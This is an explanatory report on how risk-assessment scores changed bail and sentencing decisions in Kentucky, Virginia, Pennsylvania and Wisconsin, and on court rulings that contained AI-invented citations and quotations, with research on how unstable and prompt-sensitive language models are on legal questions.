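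In their notation, θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with those settings, and ℓ for the size of its error on one case, Z. A model θ* is "performatively stable" if it has the lowest average error on the data that its own use produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), for cases Z from D(θ*)

Retraining such a model gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if:

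ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data can shift when the model changes slightly. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the model moves away from its best settings, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change when either the model or the data change. People must respond weakly enough to the predictions, compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Each retraining then reduces the remaining distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value, a fraction below 1.

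The researchers also give a simple numerical example. Adapted to a court, it has two equally large groups of defendants. If the model predicted a 50% risk of reoffending for everyone, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would reoffend. Each 10 points that the model predicts above 50% raises the actual rate by 2 points, perhaps because stricter treatment makes people lose their jobs, and each 10 points below 50% lowers it by 2.

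A county's model starts by predicting a 50% chance of reoffending for everyone. The county sees that 70% of the first group reoffend and retrains the model to predict 70% for them. That prediction raises the actual rate to 74%. After the next retraining, the model predicts 74% and the actual rate rises to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, both settle at 75%. The model is now perfectly calibrated for this group, so a check of predictions against outcomes would find no error, even though five of the 75 points exist only because of the prediction.

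The predictions in the supervision example never settle because the county uses a cut-off. When the prediction crosses 30%, the county changes its treatment of the whole group at once, so a tiny change in the model causes a large change in the data, and ε cannot be small. Real courts also use cut-offs, as in the PSA's Release Conditions Matrix, but judges sometimes depart from the recommendation, which makes the change less abrupt.

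A stable model does not always have the lowest error, a point that *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops further. In the example with two groups, the average error is lowest when the model predicts a reoffending rate of about 83% for the first group, of whom 77% then reoffend. The prediction is too high, but it moves the group's reoffending rate further from 50%, and outcomes are easier to predict when the rate is close to 0 or 100%. A bank might accept that trade, but a court that did so would be making one group of defendants more likely to reoffend in order to improve the model's accuracy.

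The theory fits the case of Adam and Ben less well than it fits a model that a county regularly retrains. It assumes that using the same model at different times produces the same data, but criminal records accumulate. A tool in its tenth year scores defendants whose records its earlier scores helped to create, even if its formula has not changed. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on simulated loan applicants, not defendants.

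### Measuring the whole loop

Researchers have measured the steps from a score to a conviction in real courts, but in separate studies of different defendants. Nobody seems to have followed the same people from one score to the next. Laufer mentions Philadelphia data in which longer sentences led to more time behind bars later, but he gives no figures.

Researchers could use Kentucky's cut-off to study this feedback. They could take defendants whose scores fell just above and just below the line in 2011, who should have been nearly alike, and compare their scores ten years later. They would have to calculate the later scores themselves, using everyone's record on a fixed date and treating each person as if arrested that day, because courts compute a second score only for people whom police arrest again.

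Such a study would have to be large. If crossing the line raised the chance of detention by 30 percentage points, and detention raised the chance of conviction by 14, conviction rates on the two sides would differ by only about 4 points. Researchers would need roughly 2,300 people on each side of the line to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

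## How judges in Kentucky and Virginia changed what risk scores did

A risk score can be correct and up to date and still have unplanned effects, because judges decide how to use it. Legislators in Kentucky recommended release without money bail for most defendants, but judges often set bail anyway. The judges who followed the recommendation most tended to work where nearly all defendants were white, so a uniform rule created a gap between Black and white defendants in release without money bail. In Virginia, judges used a sentencing score but were lenient with young people, whom it rated as especially risky.

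### Kentucky's 2011 bail law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version introduced in March 2011, which assigned points to the answers to twelve questions. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of booking, a court officer phoned a judge, who heard the defendant's risk category but not the points and decided bail in a few minutes.

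In June 2011, judges began to see a recommendation for lenient bail (release without payment) for every defendant at low or moderate risk, as a new state law required. A man with a pending case (7 points), a past misdemeanour conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) would have 13 points. That would make him a moderate risk, so the judge would see the recommendation. If he also had an earlier felony conviction, he would have 14 points and the judge would see no recommendation.

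The law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants that way. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have been 4 points, not 14. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

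The law professor Megan Stevenson published the first study of the reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, in 2018. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. The total share released, with or without bail, rose by 4 points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the tool, according to a brief by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac for the American Constitution Society (2018). One likely reason the total rose less is that many of the people who no longer had to post bail would otherwise have paid it and been released.

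By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial 13-point gain had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, had also noticed judges overriding the tool. Kentucky replaced its twelve-question score in mid-2013, so the later figures reflect a different tool, and judges' old habits may not explain all of the decline.

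Another Kentucky programme left judges much less to decide by automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that it cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The programme covered a different mix of defendants from the 2011 law, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the size of the cut suggests that leaving the choice to judges was a major reason the 2011 law had only a small effect.

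### Why the advice had any effect

Most Kentucky judges knew the risk category before June 2011, so a recommendation that only passed on information should not have changed their decisions.

Albright's 2025 draft lowers the estimated increase in lenient bail near the cut-off from 50% to between 30 and 40%. The law had also required judges to consider the risk category, which they seem to have ignored in about a fifth of earlier cases. Part of the original 50% therefore came from judges who were hearing the category for the first time.

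Albright also looked at people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Even without a label, any judge could see that they were low risk. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too, from 66%, which is hard to explain unless the recommendation itself influenced judges.

Albright's explanation is blame. In a simple model of the decision, a judge sets money bail when:

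P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

P(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant, if released without bail, misses court or is arrested again. P(detention) is the chance that he stays in jail because he cannot pay bail. Both costs are to the judge's reputation. Suppose a judge puts the cost of misconduct at 10 and the cost of detention at 2, and half of the defendants cannot pay. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so she sets bail for anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation lets her share the blame with the legislature and the cost of misconduct falls to 5, her threshold rises to 20%. She now releases defendants with risks between 10% and 20% without bail, though her estimates of their risk have not changed.

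Judges risk more by wrongly releasing a defendant than by wrongly jailing one, because only the first mistake is visible. McKay describes Keith White, whom police in Fayette County arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. If she had released him and he had committed a crime, news reports would have named her. He may well have come to court without the bail, but nobody will ever know, so nobody can blame her for setting it.

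Blame can also push judges towards detention. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after his office obtained low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. At the US immigration agency, ICE, the release rate fell by half after officials changed its software so that it could no longer recommend release, though the agency's risk predictions changed at the same time. If Albright is right, whoever writes the recommendations has considerable influence over how many people go to jail, and validating the score would not examine that influence.

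### The same advice in different counties

An earlier draft of the same paper, Albright (2024), compared bail decisions for Black and white defendants in about 142,000 Kentucky cases. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail to roughly 30% of each group. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. After the law, among defendants whose scores were low enough for the recommendation to apply, white defendants were more likely to get lenient bail than Black defendants with the same score. There was no consistent gap among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation.

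The score accounts for part of the overall gap, since Black defendants had higher scores on average. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to get lenient bail. In practice, they were 9.3 percentage points less likely.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), citing an earlier version of Albright's study, says that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. That is true of the judges taken together, but it sounds as if each judge applied a double standard. Albright's 2024 draft suggests that most of the gap came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to have their own general response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75%, and what remained could be chance. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage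 points higher responded about 4 percentage points less to the recommendation, for defendants of any race.

An invented example shows how this works. Two counties have 1,000 eligible defendants each, and neither judge treats Black and white defendants differently.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Lenient bail before | Lenient bail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 950 | 50 | 30% | 48% |
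| County B | 650 | 350 | 30% | 36% |

Before the law, 30% of each racial group gets lenient bail. Afterwards, 43% of white defendants do (690 of 1,600), compared with 37.5% of Black defendants (150 of 400). An auditor who examined either county alone would not find this gap of more than five points.

This is possible because Black people make up fewer than 5% of defendants in over half of Kentucky's counties and more than 30% in a handful. Stevenson had found the same geographic pattern, and once she allowed for separate trends in each court circuit, she found no remaining change in racial disparities. The two researchers agree on the facts more than their headlines suggest. Whether defendants stay in jail because of their race or because of their county matters a lot for fixing the problem, since training judges to treat Black and white defendants alike would not close a gap between counties.

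It is not clear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that a recommendation may offer them less political cover in racially mixed counties. But these counties probably also differ in their jails, prosecutors and caseloads, any of which might affect bail. The April 2025 draft no longer has a section on race, so this evidence comes from the earlier version.

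### Virginia's sentences and the problem of age

Virginia had introduced risk scores into felony sentencing years earlier, hoping to keep more low-risk people out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores.

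The longer sentences for people with high scores were not part of the plan to spare low-risk people, and they help explain why the plan had so little effect overall. If 100 people with low scores each serve two months less and 100 people with high scores each serve two months more, the prison population stays the same. In the American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018), Stevenson and Doleac summarize their finding that the reforms had little to no impact on incarceration rates in either state.

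Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people reduced crime, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The defendants' age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more often, so risk scores count youth against them, sometimes heavily. Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, for example, gives 5 of its 18 possible points to anyone under 21 and none to anyone over 49. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame, and Virginia judges continued to do so.

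A hypothetical court with 200 defendants and 100 prison places shows how this affects the expected gains. The defendants fall into four groups of 50.

| | Would reoffend if free | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Young, long record | 60% | 30 |
| Young, short record | 44% | 22 |
| Older, long record | 36% | 18 |
| Older, short record | 16% | 8 |

A court that followed the score would imprison all the young people, including 52 who would have reoffended. A judge who refuses to count youth against anyone and goes by the record would imprison the first and third groups, including 48 who would have reoffended. The judge may have known the risks and decided that a 19-year-old with a short record should not go to prison before a 45-year-old with a long one. An analyst who assumes that judges care only about preventing crime would attribute the difference of four to bad prediction. Stevenson and Doleac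 warn that earlier studies may have exaggerated judges' prediction errors in this way.

Overriding the score also protected young people. Pruss, citing a later version of the study, notes that the tool would have lengthened their sentences if judges had followed it. Whether the overrides were a failure depends on the purpose of sentencing, which a developer cannot settle by making the model more accurate.

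Virginia judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score, according to Pruss's summary. This alone doesn't show that the scores caused the difference, because judges may have sentenced Black defendants more harshly before they had scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in racial disparities statewide, but they found some signs of an increase in the courts that used the scores most.

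Judges also differed in how they used the score. *Judging Risk*, by the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, found that Virginia judges' use of risk assessment was "highly variable" and their opinions of it quite divided, although other states regarded Virginia as a model. Two people with the same score and the same offence could therefore get different sentences because one judge trusted the score and the other did not. They might have got different sentences before the tool for other reasons, but reducing such differences was one of the arguments for having it.

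### A Pennsylvania tool that judges did not notice

Pennsylvania is the extreme case. A 2010 state law required a risk tool for sentencing, and the state's sentencing commission spent most of a decade building one. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public statements about the tool, nearly all hostile. Many critics expected the tool to increase racial bias. The commission removed the most disputed features one by one, including the display of the score.

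By the time courts began using the tool in July 2020, judges saw only a small text box on the sentencing form. It read "Additional Information" if the defendant was at low or high risk and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a background report from the probation service, which might help the judge find an alternative to prison.

Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and commission staff. Only two judges consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless". Several asked Pruss to show them where the box was on the form. One could not believe that the county had such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

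The judges' main objection was practical. The tool was meant to influence when they ordered background reports, and they already had settled habits about that. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful anyway, since in many counties they contain only what a judge can learn by asking the defendant. Distrust of algorithms explains little of their resistance. About half of the judges worried that a formula ignores a defendant's humanity, and some mentioned racial bias, but most supported using risk tools somewhere in the justice system.

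Following the advice could have done harm. A report can take 60 days or more, so a low-risk person facing a short sentence might have spent longer in jail waiting for it than the sentence would have lasted. Because the box used the same words for low-risk and high-risk defendants, a judge who knew it came from a risk tool might also have mistaken a low-risk defendant for a high-risk one.

Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. Those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues, which makes their ignorance of this one more striking. Pruss has campaigned against such technology and says so in the paper, but the commission's own analysis supports her main point, since it found that judges ordered background reports no more often after the tool was introduced than before.

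She also argues that states should abolish risk tools because they cost a great deal and achieve nothing. The Pennsylvania case only weakly supports this, because critics had removed most of what might have influenced a judge. In some counties, judges already received a more detailed risk assessment from probation officers, and a few liked it. The better lesson comes from the outside audit that the commission ordered in 2019. Auditors from Carnegie Mellon University checked the tool's accuracy and fairness, then projected its effects by assuming that judges would always follow it, apparently without asking judges whether they would.

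### A randomised trial in Dane County

In Kentucky and Virginia, researchers had to compare periods before and after a reform, when other things may have changed too. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that avoided this problem. Staff calculated the PSA for every arrested person, but the judge received it only in randomly selected cases. The judge then chose between release on a signature and cash bail.

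The researchers analysed 1,891 first arrests and found that seeing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. But with the PSA, the judge seemed less harsh towards women and stricter with men rated as risky, while racial differences stayed about the same. The researchers treat these results as suggestive.

"Little effect" should be read with caution, because the Dane County trial may have been too small to reliably detect an effect as large as Kentucky's, where the reform raised releases by four percentage points. If a quarter of defendants got cash bail, a trial of this size would have a margin of error of about four points either way. A judge who sees the PSA in every second case may also learn from it how to assess the others, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups.

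In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues re-examined the trial to test whether the PSA helped the judge impose cash bail on defendants who would otherwise miss court or commit a crime, and spare those who would not. It did not improve accuracy. They also estimated that automatically following the PSA's recommendations would have produced worse decisions than the judge made either with or without the PSA. An early version of the paper reported that the PSA recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

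### The errors of unaided judges

None of this shows that courts are better off without scores. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case for algorithms in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using bail decisions from New York City. As Albright summarises the result, jail populations could fall by 42% with no change in crime rates if an algorithm made the decisions. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and many of those released later missed court or were arrested again. The judges also jailed people with much lower risks.

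Unaided judges also respond to events that have nothing to do with the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. They also compared judges' overrides with what an algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look less accurate merely for being more lenient. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better.

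Nobody monitors an unaided judge. Unlike a risk score, a judge who detains too many people on instinct leaves no written prediction that someone can later compare with the outcome. Risk tools should be compared with the judges a county actually has, rather than with the fair and careful judge that critics often use as the comparison.

The simulated gains were probably real, but they depended on conditions that courts did not provide. The simulation replaced the judge, whereas Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County gave the judge advice. Their tools were also much simpler. The Kentucky score and the PSA were short checklists, while Kleinberg and colleagues used machine learning on detailed case records. This may be why an algorithm outperformed the judges in New York and the PSA did worse than the judge in Dane County, though the judges could have differed as much as the tools did.

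Ranking defendants by risk more accurately also does not determine how many to detain. With the New York algorithm, a city could have jailed fewer people with no increase in crime, or jailed the same number and had less crime. An elected judge choosing between these may prefer full jails for fear of a single visible mistake. Virginia's judges had a different aim when they were lenient with young defendants. A simulation that measures success only by crime and detention leaves out both motives.

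Replacing the judge with the algorithm would remove good overrides as well as bad ones. Pruss cites a study of a Pennsylvania algorithm that screens reports of child neglect, in which the staff who took the calls reduced the racial gap that the algorithm would have produced by itself. But people can also fail to override a score that is wrong, as the Dutch probation officers did when they usually agreed with a miscalculated one. For most courts, nobody knows whether good or bad overrides are more common.

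Pennsylvania's commission checked whether its tool had changed anything, but most of what is known about these effects comes from university researchers and economists with access to court records. They learned of the effects in Kentucky only because the state shared its data and its staff explained the procedures. The records held the risk category but not the points, so Albright had to rebuild each score from the defendant's history. The records also did not show what the officer had told the judge on the phone. By the time Stevenson published her study, the bail law was seven years old and most of its early effect was gone.

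## Judges who used language models, and the errors in their rulings

A risk score only gives a judge a number, but a language model can write part of the ruling. Since 2025, judges have issued rulings containing made-up quotations and citations to cases that don't exist. For some of these rulings, the judge or the judge's staff had used a chatbot. For others, the judge signed an order that drew on a lawyer's AI-generated work.

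### Two federal orders from the summer of 2025

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, defence lawyers sent him a list of errors, part of which appeared on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The opinion misstated the outcomes of three real cases, describing lawsuits as allowed to go ahead when judges had dismissed them. Many quotations did not appear in the decisions cited for them, and others were wrongly attributed to the defendants. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* mentions a line in which the chief executive claimed to have "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", although nobody had alleged that the chief executive said this.

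Neals withdrew the opinion. In October, after questions from Senator Charles Grassley, Neals (2025) explained in a letter that a law student interning in his office had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals had banned such use in his office, but only verbally. His staff normally review every draft several times and check its citations with software, but this time someone filed an early draft that had not gone through the review.

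Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued the second order on 20 July 2025, temporarily stopping the state from enforcing a law against diversity programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the case file. Again, someone filed a draft without the review and the citation check.

According to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025), the order named plaintiffs and defendants who had no part in the case. The law firm Dechert's newsletter *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) adds that the order contained made-up extracts from the law and statements by people who do not exist. The state's lawyers noticed quickly, and Wingate replaced the order on 23 July. MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from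 judge over AI use* (2026) reports that he declined to explain the errors at the time. On 1 August he described them as "clerical".

Both judges blamed a missed step. That explanation is plausible for Neals but less convincing for Wingate, because his replacement order also cited a ruling that does not exist, according to Stieber (2026), in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*. Either his staff skipped the review again, three days after skipping it had caused embarrassment, or they did it and missed the error. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and has staff attach a printed copy of every cited case, which is a good precaution because it would reveal any case that doesn't exist.

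The lawyers who caught these errors represented the side that had just lost, so they had good reason to read closely. Even then, the judges did not confirm that their staff had used chatbots until a senator asked. The footnote in Neals's final opinion, as quoted in his letter, mentions a preliminary draft that the court had "inadvertently issued" but does not mention ChatGPT.

### What the Mississippi order cost

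In August 2025, Wingate issued a longer-lasting injunction against the same law. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, overturned it on 22 October 2026 and sent the case to a different judge. Before a court blocks a whole law on free-speech grounds, it has to work out what the law covers and weigh the unconstitutional uses against the constitutional ones. The Fifth Circuit's main objection was that Wingate had done almost none of this legal analysis and had cited only two cases on the point.

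The errors in the July order counted against him too. Brewer (2026), in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, reports that one of the appeals judges asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. It is hard to see how anyone could be, since a ruling gives the reasons its author chose to write down, and an invented case may have persuaded the judge or may have been added to support a conclusion he had already reached.

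The panel wrote in its ruling that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to suit a policy agenda. This is a jibe, not a finding about how Wingate produced the injunction. In his letter, he admits to AI use only in the July order.

The teachers, students and parents who challenged the law now have to argue their case before a new judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the law could take effect seven days after their deadline to seek a rehearing. They would probably have lost the injunction anyway, given the panel's view of its reasoning, but they had no say in how the judge's clerk did the research.

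### When a lawyer's invention becomes the court's

American trial judges often ask one side's lawyer to draft an order, which the judge then edits and signs. This saves time, but a lawyer's unchecked chatbot text can become a ruling without anyone at the court using AI.

In 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled a trial court's order that cited invented cases. Nimat Shahid had asked the trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of the case by publication, a method for people who cannot be reached directly. The trial court refused, relying on two fictitious cases. Freed (2025), in *Georgia court confronts lawyers' apparent use of AI*, traces them to the husband's lawyer, who had cited them against her request. The appeal decision, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), also gave Shahid a new hearing and imposed a penalty for a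 frivolous motion.

Less than a year later, the same thing happened in a murder case. Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence for chasing and shooting a driver after a hit-and-run. When she asked for a new trial, the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI software to write the state's briefs and a proposed order denying the request. Leslie later admitted that she had not checked the citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) links to both versions of the order. Leslie's version was 37 pages long and the one the judge signed was 33, so somebody had edited it, but nine false or misused citations remained.

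The judge signed that order on 12 September 2025. The errors came out six months later, when Payne's appeal reached the Georgia Supreme Court. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don't exist* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Nels Peterson waited until both sides had finished their arguments, then told Leslie that at least five of the cited cases did not exist and at least five more did not support the point they were cited for. Payne's lawyer, who apparently had not raised the problem before, looked more closely at the filings and said there was "no question" that AI had produced them.

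The initial count of nine was too low. According to Law & Crime's *Prosecutor suspended by Georgia Supreme Court for citing fake, AI-generated cases* (2026), Leslie identified twelve more bad citations in her briefs to the trial court and withdrew another nine from her brief to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court suspended her from practising before it, cancelled the trial court's order and told that court to write a new one without fake or misattributed citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.'s Office* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's advice that trial judges should read every proposed order knowing that AI may have written it.

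Payne may get the same ruling again, with better citations. Even so, she has waited months longer for a decision on whether her trial was fair, and the court complained that the episode had "sidetracked" it from that question.

### Judges who did the searching themselves

Dechert reports that a state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator he had used ChatGPT for research, and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist.

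In August 2025, a junior civil judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh relied on four invented rulings to reject an objection in a property dispute. The judge told the state's High Court that this was a first attempt at using an AI tool. The High Court let the decision stand because it thought the legal principle was correct without them. In early 2026, India's Supreme Court took a harsher view and said that basing a decision on fake judgments was misconduct, which is more serious than an error.

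The High Court's approach is attractive to the winning party, who would otherwise bear the consequences of someone else's mistake. But the appeal judges must decide the legal question again because they can no longer rely on the lower court's reasons, so the losing party in effect gets one real decision instead of two.

### What 2,184 known cases leave out

Most figures on invented citations come from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with them. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 cases on the list as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American.

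eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) counted 149 cases on the list in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, an average of just under three new cases a day. Since then the average has been about five a day. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Charlotin was already seeing five or six a day in December, so the daily number seems to have levelled off.

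Very few of these entries concern mistakes by judges. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains that he looks for decisions in which generative AI produced false content, and that he does not track the wider universe of fake citations. In practice, this usually means that a judge caught a lawyer or a person without one. Only about 20 of the American entries name neither, and those 20 include expert witnesses and prosecutors as well as judges. (A few mixed entries name a lawyer and a judge together.)

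An error in a ruling reaches the list only if someone looks up the citation, fails to find it and complains, and a court then discusses the matter in writing. A losing party without a lawyer may never look anything up, and a winning party who notices the error has little reason to mention it. Shahid and Payne both appealed, but if nobody appeals, there may be no second court to write about the error.

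The count therefore fits almost any number of undetected errors. The 2,184 known cases mean that courts have missed about 240 if they catch nine in ten, or nearly 20,000 if they catch one in ten. Growth in the count is also ambiguous, because it could come from more errors or from more people looking for them. eDiscovery Today argues against the second explanation on the grounds that better detection should also have uncovered many older cases. But that assumes people are rechecking rulings from 2023 and 2024, which hardly anyone has a reason to do.

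Searching can turn up more cases of invented citations. Officials in England and Wales publish no figures on the problem, and reporters from *The Guardian* searched for cases themselves. They found at least 25 from 2026, according to GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation. To learn how common invented citations are in rulings, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample, and nobody seems to have published such a study.

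### Real cases with the wrong contents

An invented case is the easiest kind of error to find, because a search for it finds nothing. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports on an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 26% were real cases described incorrectly, and 20% were false quotations. A program that checks only whether a case exists would miss almost half of these errors.

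The true share of misdescribed cases is probably higher, since these figures cover only the errors that people found. If readers notice 60% of invented cases but only 20% of misdescribed ones, there are about 88 invented cases for every 53 found, and 130 misdescribed ones for every 26 found. These detection rates are hypothetical, but if the real gap is similar, misdescription is the more common error.

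The CorMedix opinion contained both kinds of error. It reversed the outcomes of three real cases, whose names and numbers could all have been correct, so someone had to read each decision to find the mistake.

Legal research products that retrieve real documents can still cite a real case for a statement the case does not support. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites error rates of 17 to 33% from tests of older products.

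Asking the model to repair its own work is risky. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the decision they came from.

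Deleting an invented case does not remove the statement that relied on it. According to Vaquill AI, a federal court in Oregon called it a cover-up in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* when a filing dropped fake cases but kept the claims about the law. The same could happen in a ruling. If the trial court in Payne's case removes nine bad citations but keeps every sentence they supported, the new order will pass a citation check even though its reasoning is no better.

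Omissions are even harder to detect. Suppose a clerk asks a model to summarise two 40-page briefs, and the summary leaves out the defendant's argument that the lawsuit was filed too late. The judge never considers the argument, but every citation in the ruling is correct. The defendant's lawyer will probably notice that the ruling doesn't mention it, but judges often reject weak arguments without discussing them, so the omission looks deliberate.

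### Experiments with a model in the judge's place

Researchers have also tested models that make the whole decision. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or went against it. By comparing decisions across the versions, they could separate the effect of sympathy, which should not matter legally, from the effect of precedent, which should.

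Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges responded to the defendant's character and hardly at all to precedent. Law students who had taken the same test decided much like the model. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing GPT-4o to decide more like a judge, but none worked.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a case that had also been given to 61 federal judges, about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached what the researchers considered the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. This comparison may be unfair to the judges, because in some versions of the case the law was a flexible standard rather than a fixed rule, and a judge who weighs a flexible standard differently has not clearly made a mistake.

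These results count in favour of the models, and anyone who worries about arbitrary judges should take them seriously. But they provide little evidence about invented citations, because the researchers supplied the relevant law and facts and the model had nothing to look up, whereas the errors in New Jersey came from research.

Indifference to sympathy also may not always be a virtue. In sentencing, the law often lets judges consider a defendant's youth or hardship, as Virginia's judges did when they were lenient with young people who had high risk scores. A model that drafts sentencing decisions and gives such facts little weight could make sentences harsher across a whole state without an error in any individual ruling.

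### The same question with a different answer

A judge who asks a model a legal question once cannot tell whether it would give the same answer again. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme took 500 questions from real cases in which two parties had competing arguments, and asked leading models of the time which party should win. They repeated each question word for word, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. Every model sometimes changed its answer, the least stable on around half of the questions and the most stable on around a tenth.

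These questions were deliberately hard, and newer models may answer more consistently, but the cause of the inconsistency remains. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences in the computation can determine which one the model picks. One different word early in an answer can then lead to a different conclusion.

Suppose a model favours the plaintiff in 60% of its answers to a close question and the defendant in the rest. A clerk in a hurry will ask once and get a confident answer with no sign of this inconsistency. Asking twice would reveal it 48% of the time, and asking five times would reveal it 91% of the time.

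In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Jonathan Choi (2025) also found that models' judgements about the ordinary meaning of legal language depended heavily on how he phrased the prompt. This is awkward for a court because the person who writes the prompt may already favour one answer. "Does the contract cover flood damage?" and "Is there any reading on which the contract excludes flood damage?" may produce different answers, and the ruling will not show which question the clerk asked.

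### When the company changes the model

The Public Safety Assessment, a bail score, uses a published formula that stays the same until somebody decides to change it. A court that uses a public chatbot has no such assurance, because the company can replace or adjust the model at any time without changing the product's name.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared how well GPT-4 could tell prime numbers from composite ones in March and June 2023. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which is no better than guessing, partly because the June version was less responsive to instructions to reason step by step. The experiment shows that a prompt can stop working within three months even when the user changes nothing, although it tested a model that is now long out of date on a task that courts don't need.

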